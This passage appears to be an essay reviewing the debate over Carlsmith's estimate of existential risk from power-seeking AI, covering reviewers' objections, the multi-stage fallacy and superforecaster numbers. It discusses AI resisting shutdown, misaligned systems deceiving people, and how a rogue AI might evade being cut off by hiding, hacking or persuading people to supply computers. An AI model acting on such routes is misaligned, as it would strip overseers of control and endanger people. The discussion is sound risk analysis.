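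Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which designers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that going there is the best choice under most goals. If real AIs would behave like this, the danger is easy to remove. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting is much the same, then we can't tell by counting options whether it would resist shutdown either.

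His more basic objection is that training doesn't pick values by shuffling them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her would prefer robbery if you swapped the two values, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become a robber, and listing more crimes wouldn't make that more likely. Garfinkel's toy car example illustrates the same point from the trainer's side.

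These are strong objections to using the theorem as evidence about real AI systems, but they give much weaker support for a probability of 0.1%. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that a wide range of agents would go to catastrophic lengths for power. That is much weaker than showing that almost none would, and Carlsmith's premises require only some deployed systems to do so.

In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, he says, an AI's choice about whether to seek power is much more complicated.

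### Teaching goals with training data

Wallace was optimistic about alignment for a different reason. By Carlsmith's summary, he suspected that nobody would know how to build APS systems without also understanding their goals, and doubted that we would teach AIs goals through anything as crude as training data. Anonymous 1 similarly thought that making AI more capable might require better control over its decisions.

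Current models learn from training data, and much of the process is crude. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then adjust it with examples of good answers and with ratings from people or other models. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results, such as writing code that passes tests. Developers don't write a goal directly into the model. Wallace seems to have been wrong about the method, and developers have built very capable models without understanding the models' motivations in much detail. He could still point out, as Thorstad does, that this training has given models a good grasp of what people want.

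Some stages of training look more dangerous than others. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, text prediction alone looks increasingly unlikely to create a coherent misaligned agent. The essay also considers the risk that enough reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks will favour misaligned agents, because gaining resources and power helps with such tasks. Its author had earlier put the chance of this being catastrophic at 20–25%.

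### Could people stop a rogue system?

Aschenbrenner thought correction would be much easier than Carlsmith assumed, because societies already cope with powerful agents whose aims they don't share. He wrote that China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and is probably power-seeking, yet competition keeps it in check. He added that an APS system would arrive in a world full of other AIs, which could defend computer networks and help people fight back. He expected people to win unless one system pulled ahead very suddenly or many systems deceived everyone in the same way for years.

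Carlsmith replied that humans can lose power even if no single AI wins. No single human has taken over the world, and people constantly keep one another in check, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans as a whole. He asked Aschenbrenner to imagine powerful AIs that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. These AIs might keep one another in check indefinitely, but humans could no longer compete with any of them.

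So people would need to keep up with the misaligned systems, either by building aligned systems that are just as capable or by relying on other advantages, such as existing armies or useful work from AIs they don't fully trust. Carlsmith thought the second option would be a temporary fix at best. Aschenbrenner expected it to be easy to tell one AI to fight another. Carlsmith doubted it, partly because anyone who wanted their AI to win would be tempted to give it more freedom and resources. The AIs also wouldn't have to conspire. If nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

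The chimpanzee comparison is a good answer to the argument from competition, but it leaves out that humans design AIs, test them and decide which ones to keep, an important advantage that chimpanzees never had over humans. Carlsmith expected a lot of bargaining between humans and the weaker misaligned AIs, and took some comfort from that.

Aschenbrenner's most concrete suggestion was to cut off a rogue system's computing power. The US Navy could intercept shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy data centres. Carlsmith pointed out that training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so a trained system could be dangerous with only a small share of the world's supply. It might hide, and it might get more computers by buying them, hacking into them or persuading people to provide them. Governments might not agree that anything was wrong. The plan would work best against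 an AI that did something dramatic from a known location.

Aschenbrenner also thought societies were far too cautious about new technology. He pointed out that regulators paused a COVID-19 vaccine over very rare side effects, and that no country tried to speed up vaccine testing in 2020 by deliberately infecting volunteers. Carlsmith agreed that this caution could help, but cited gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as a counterexample.

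### Would a warning shot help?

Soares expected few AI failures to be both huge and survivable. He argued that a million hours of work by six-year-olds may achieve nothing where a million hours by fourteen-year-olds would succeed. If AI crosses a threshold like that over a weekend, it could go from harmless to unstoppable without causing a trillion-dollar disaster that people survive. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he was thinking about revising his estimate for Disempowerment. He had similarly told Aschenbrenner that few AIs would be able to scare the world into a moratorium but unable to take over.

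Soares also expected society to fail to act on any warning it got. He called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and bet that governments wouldn't even stop gain-of-function research, which he thought had doubtful benefits and the support of only a few academics. AI, he argued, would have huge profits and powerful companies behind it. Carlsmith found the COVID-19 example "fairly compelling", but noted how strongly people had reacted to nuclear accidents that were much smaller than the pandemic, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

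He then described a much worse failure, in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a bioweapon before humanity stops it by turning off the entire internet and destroying many computers. He could readily imagine research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought an AI was very unlikely to have just the right level of ability to cause such a failure.

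For a disaster that size, then, they disagreed mainly about whether it would happen. Smaller warnings are harder to judge, because COVID-19 and Chernobyl support opposite conclusions. Governments have since taken some interest in AI risk without a disaster. Thorstad mentions Britain's 2023 international summit and the AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. The state's governor vetoed the bill, so their interest is only modest evidence against Soares.

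Anonymous 1 was much more hopeful. According to Carlsmith's summary, this reviewer expected warning shots and feedback to prevent high-impact failures, and rejected the comparison with climate change because far fewer actors could build APS systems than can emit carbon. Anonymous 1 assigned 10% to High-Impact Failures but 90% to Disempowerment. These answers are consistent if society usually corrects problems early, since a trillion dollars of damage would then be a sign that correction had already failed.

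According to Carlsmith's summary, Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people might voluntarily hand power to AIs. This possibility makes warning shots less useful, because missiles and moratoriums are little help against systems that people want to keep using. Carlsmith had given Aschenbrenner a similar example, in which superintelligent chimpanzees gain power because they are so useful that some people employ them despite knowing the risks. But he was unsure how to classify a world in which AIs take over through voluntary trade, and called it an edge case of his definition of disempowerment.

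### Would losing power be a catastrophe?

Aschenbrenner, who put the probability of Catastrophe at only 50%, argued that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and would probably win. He therefore thought an AI that did take over would more likely be "subtly misaligned". For example, it might maximise GDP, properly understood, but neglect opera. He thought present-day society already does something similar, and compared the result to your least favourite political party winning power.

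Carlsmith replied that this depends on correction being easy. In most of the cases he had in mind, people badly want to stop what's happening and can't. He also doubted that the GDP world would be pleasant. GDP and human welfare tend to rise together now, but they probably wouldn't if a powerful system pushed GDP as high as possible. He worried that AIs would care about things that have nothing to do with what people value, not that they would be evil like the Nazis.

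Aschenbrenner's 50% fits better with another of his arguments, that AIs might have better values than ours, than with subtle misalignment, because he had already mostly excluded subtle cases from his 20% for Disempowerment. Evolution is a crude process and still produced human morality, so he saw no reason why training an AI couldn't do the same. Carlsmith asked whether he really thought a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would end up with something like human morality. That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects good values by default, but a weaker one if developers train systems on human moral judgements.

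Tarsney's doubt was about what people owe to AIs. In Carlsmith's summary, Tarsney finds it plausible that, where AIs disempower humanity, humans should have given them power but didn't. Garfinkel described how this could happen. People might enslave AIs or create ones whose experiences are bad, and losing power by accident might then be better than keeping it. Carlsmith's report allows that some AIs might matter morally and that humans might eventually be right to hand over power. His reply to Aschenbrenner doesn't settle the matter, because Carlsmith assumes that the click-maximising AIs in his example of a world without human control are unconscious. If the AIs that took over had lives worth caring about, their interests would count as well as the loss to humans.

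## Whether multiplying six probabilities gives too low an answer

The three reviewers with the highest estimates, Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, all objected to how Carlsmith calculates his overall probability. Soares and Kokotajlo cited the multi-stage fallacy, the alleged error of splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and so getting too low a total. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares ran, coined the term.

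### Soares's arithmetic

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, whatever the step is. The product of *n* steps is then near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 64 (1.6%) for six steps and 1 in 8 (12.5%) for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

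Small changes in the six answers change their product a lot. Six answers of 60% give about 5%, six of 70% give 12%, six of 80% give 26%, and six of 90% give 53%. Someone who lowers every answer by ten percentage points can halve the product without any single answer looking odd.

Soares thought the later probabilities should often be very high, because whatever makes the early steps come true may also make the later ones come true. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. If Trump was a much better campaigner than Silver thought, he was likely to get through all of them. Someone who imagines Trump surviving the first three stages should therefore become much more confident that he would survive the fourth.

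Carlsmith warned in the report that readers may struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true and to adjust their later answers enough, and that they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. He also called his overall estimate a lower bound, because some catastrophes don't fit the six premises. An early commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had questioned the step from the probability of the six-premise scenarios to the probability of any catastrophe from misaligned AI. But Carlsmith thought that the six premises covered most of what worried him, and that a shorter argument could hide how many things have to go wrong.

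### Starting from survival

Besides the three-premise version that Soares used, Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument positively, as a case that humanity will be fine. Soares thought the shorter version helped a bit but the positive version didn't help at all. In the positive version, humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the original six premises is false. Six answers of 50% therefore give a 63 in 64 chance of avoiding it, which is equivalent to multiplying them to get a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe.

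Soares suggested also writing an argument in which survival needs several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these weren't his own numbers. He argued that someone trying to be modest can get a high or a low estimate of risk depending on which outcome they split into steps, so they should make both arguments and reconcile the answers.

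Lifland made a related objection using board games. Good players often think about "win conditions", positions from which they'd feel confident of winning, and he thought people should think about AI similarly. Humanity's win condition would be a situation in which nobody is likely to build a system that takes over. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to ask how likely some particular set of systems is to disempower humanity, and Lifland thought this makes it hard to properly account for how many developers there might be. For example, if 50 developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 64%.

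Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that the report could have stressed this more. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI and risks that have nothing to do with AI. Lifland answered that even someone who only wants to avoid obvious catastrophes has to know which situations would be stable. This seems right, and identifying those situations doesn't require forecasting the whole future.

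### Carlsmith's replies to Soares

Carlsmith mainly replied that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you'll be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thought the skill lies in splitting an argument into as many parts as it actually has. For this argument, he considered three parts close to the minimum, because advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to deal with it.

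If one underlying cause links several premises, Carlsmith would make that cause a premise. In the Trump case, he would have the forecaster estimate directly how likely Trump is to be a very effective campaigner, and also allow for Trump winning without being one. For AI, he suggested several possible common causes: a fast take-off (a sudden jump in AI abilities), general incompetence in society's response, or Yudkowsky being right about things in general. However, he saw no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when APS systems arrive or how well society responds.

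He also pointed out that the survival argument works only if humanity is doomed whenever one of the three conditions fails. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Suppose humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails. The total chance of survival would then be 22.5% + (30% × 77.5%), or about 46%, which is about twice Soares's figure. Carlsmith's list of premises is also incomplete, because it leaves out some ways to fail.

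Soares agreed that some arguments have many necessary steps, but he thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low. He also thought that anyone who structures an argument this way needs unusual skill at giving extreme probabilities to the later steps, and he didn't see that skill in the report.

### Evidence from the reviewers' numbers

Nanda's answers look most like the pattern Soares described. His first five are between 50% and 70%, his sixth is 98%, and their product is 9%. If each of the first five had been ten points higher, the product would have been 19%. But someone who thought carefully about each premise could also give five answers in that range, so the pattern doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

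Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him. He wrote afterwards that he would have guessed "closer to a couple percent", and that the number of steps might have biased his answer downwards, even if the argument really does have many steps. He may have failed to raise his later answers enough after assuming the earlier premises. His guess may also have been too high, since people often underestimate how quickly a product shrinks. A tendency to answer too close to 50% can't explain the low result, because he gave 15% for Alignment Difficulty and 30% for two other premises. Six answers of 50% would have given him 1.6%, which is closer to his guess.

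Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate for the same scenarios was 65%. Small increases in his answers would remove the difference. His five answers after Timelines have a geometric mean of about 89%, and raising that to about 97% would bring the product up to 65%. Few people can reliably tell 89% from 97% when imagining a world several steps removed from their own. So for someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo, the six-step method gives a less stable answer than it seems to.

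Soares got 77% from the three-premise version of the argument and then, with quick answers to the nearest 5%, 69% from the six-premise version. This is the most direct test, because the same person estimated nearly the same thing with different numbers of steps. The result fits his theory, but he had predicted it before he chose the numbers, and rounding alone could produce an eight-point gap.

Carlsmith's own estimate was slightly lower with three premises than with six. He gave the three premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% from the six. If he had just been picking moderate numbers, the shorter argument should have given a much higher total. However, he deliberately made the versions consistent, and he said he was used to thinking in terms of six premises, so this isn't an independent check.

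Most of the other reviewers' overall estimates are very close to the product of their probabilities for the six premises. This is weak evidence that multiplying gives the right answer, because they may have produced their overall estimates by multiplying. Lifland wrote out the multiplication as his answer to the overall question. A better test would ask some people for the overall probability before they see the premises, and ask others about the premises first. A difference between the two groups would show that the method affects people's answers, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

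### The superforecaster panel

The panel of 21 superforecasters whose results Carlsmith linked to in 2023 also answered a question about the fallacy. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, started the forecasting project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took it over after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company.

The superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, gave their first answers separately in September 2022. They could then discuss the questions and challenge one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters also added forecasts. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round.

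In the new question, forecasters were told about the worry that many premises lead to low numbers. They were then asked whether the product of their answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and if so, in which direction.

For 17 of the 21 forecasters, the September numbers allow a clear comparison between the product of the six probabilities and the stated overall estimate. The two match closely for 13 of them. For three of the other four, the overall estimate is higher, as we would expect from the fallacy. Their products are 2.8%, 0.4% and 0.007%, and their overall estimates are 5%, 15% and 5% respectively. For the fourth, the product is 16% and the overall estimate is 12%.

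The two largest gaps are poor evidence that the direct estimates were better, because both forecasters probably misunderstood or lost track of the conditions. One gave 15% overall but only 10% for Catastrophe, assuming the five earlier premises were true. The probability that all six premises are true can't be higher than the probability of the last one given the others. The other forecaster gave 5% overall and 6% for Catastrophe. Those answers are consistent only if the first five premises are more than 80% likely to all be true, but this forecaster gave just 7% for High-Impact Failures, one of those five.

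The final medians differ from Carlsmith's original numbers in a striking way:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The product of the superforecasters' first three medians is about twice Carlsmith's, and the product of their last three is about a fiftieth of his. They thought a hard alignment problem was more likely than he did, but they had much more faith in people's ability to prevent or contain the damage. A preference for moderate answers can't explain their median of 5% for Disempowerment, which is far from 50%. Some forecasters may still not have fully imagined a world in which AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

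The six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the overall median. This gap could arise without the fallacy, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people answer two questions. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% to both. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median answer to each question is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%.

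The product of the medians can also be higher than the median overall estimate. In September 2022 the panel's medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times the median overall estimate of 0.3%. This doesn't show that multiplying makes people too pessimistic, because testing that requires each person's own numbers.

### What the panel's 6% refers to

The panel also gave a median probability of 6% that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will by 2200 go extinct or have its future potential drastically reduced because it lost control of AGI. The 1% does not assume that AGI or APS systems will exist, and it covers only the period to 2070, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence that a direct question produces a much higher answer.

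Accounting for these differences removes much of the gap. The panel put AGI by 2070 at 40%. If every catastrophe in its 1% happened in a world with AGI, the probability of catastrophe given AGI would be 2.5% (1% ÷ 40%), which is the highest it could be. The extra 130 years would then have to multiply the risk by 2.4 to reach 6%.

Another group of superforecasters gave answers that make such an increase plausible. They took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 78 of them put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. In a survey after the tournament, their median was 1% by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, and extending the end date to 2200 raised it to 3%. These questions covered only extinction, so the answers aren't directly comparable with Good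 Judgment's, but they show that the panel's 6% and 1% can be consistent without any multi-stage fallacy.

### Carlsmith's revised estimate

In notes from May 2022, Carlsmith put his estimate above 10% but gave no reason and no new probabilities for the premises. The new estimate was above his usual range, since he had written in 2021 that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

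Several different changes could have produced Carlsmith's new figure. One is the revision to Disempowerment that he had mentioned to Soares, since doubling that premise's probability to 80% would by itself give 10.3%. Raising only Timelines and Incentives to 100% would give 9.9%. The new figure therefore can't be counted as a concession to the multi-stage objection.

When Good Judgment's results came out in October 2023, Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' estimates, and he didn't give a new number. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. They gave only a 40% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which he thought was largely a philosophical question. Still, he said their lower numbers and other outside evidence had made him somewhat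 more sceptical of his own reasoning.

### The argument since 2025

The dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and gave five reasons why humanity might escape. People might never build superintelligent agents (10%), ordinary training might align them (70%), better methods might align them if it doesn't (70%), a near miss might lead people to shut them down (60%), or the agents might be unable to defeat humanity (20%). Each figure assumes that none of the earlier ones has happened. The chance that none of the five happens is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

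The blogger knew about the multi-stage fallacy and denied committing it, arguing that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying you have assumed the earlier steps doesn't mean you have adjusted your later answers enough. He agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but thought the blogger's estimate had all three of the problems Yudkowsky had identified: too little adjustment between steps, overlooked routes to disaster, and a preference for moderate probabilities.

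The first problem is clearest in the two answers of 70%. If ordinary training has failed to align superintelligence, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, which is a reason to lower the chance that other methods will work. Lowering it from 70% to 40% would double the total to 5.2%. Harms's examples of missing routes were people using an aligned system to do something terrible, a single rogue system among many aligned ones, and humans gradually losing influence. The 2.6% excludes other ways that AI might destroy or disempower humanity, which the blogger counted separately at about 8%.

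Harms also showed that multiplication can make the risk look too high. Suppose someone divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Multiplying those chances implies a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century. But someone who thinks survival through 2092 would be good evidence of safety should put the chance of surviving 2093 well above 99%.

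In a separate exchange on LessWrong, one critic dismissed Carlsmith's 5% as an example of the fallacy and said it included only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another commenter pointed out that Incentives is a narrower claim, about strong incentives to build APS systems, and the critic accepted the correction. The commenter put that premise at 90%, perhaps 95%, allowing that some other kind of system might be more competitive by the time APS systems are feasible. But the commenter still agreed that the report committed the fallacy, because AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems.

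Raising Incentives to 95% would lift Carlsmith's original total only from 5.1% to 6.1%. Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment could rise much more, since he put each at 40%. The objection is a good reason to check whether those two estimates are too low, but changing them still requires evidence about alignment and about how well society would respond to a serious failure.
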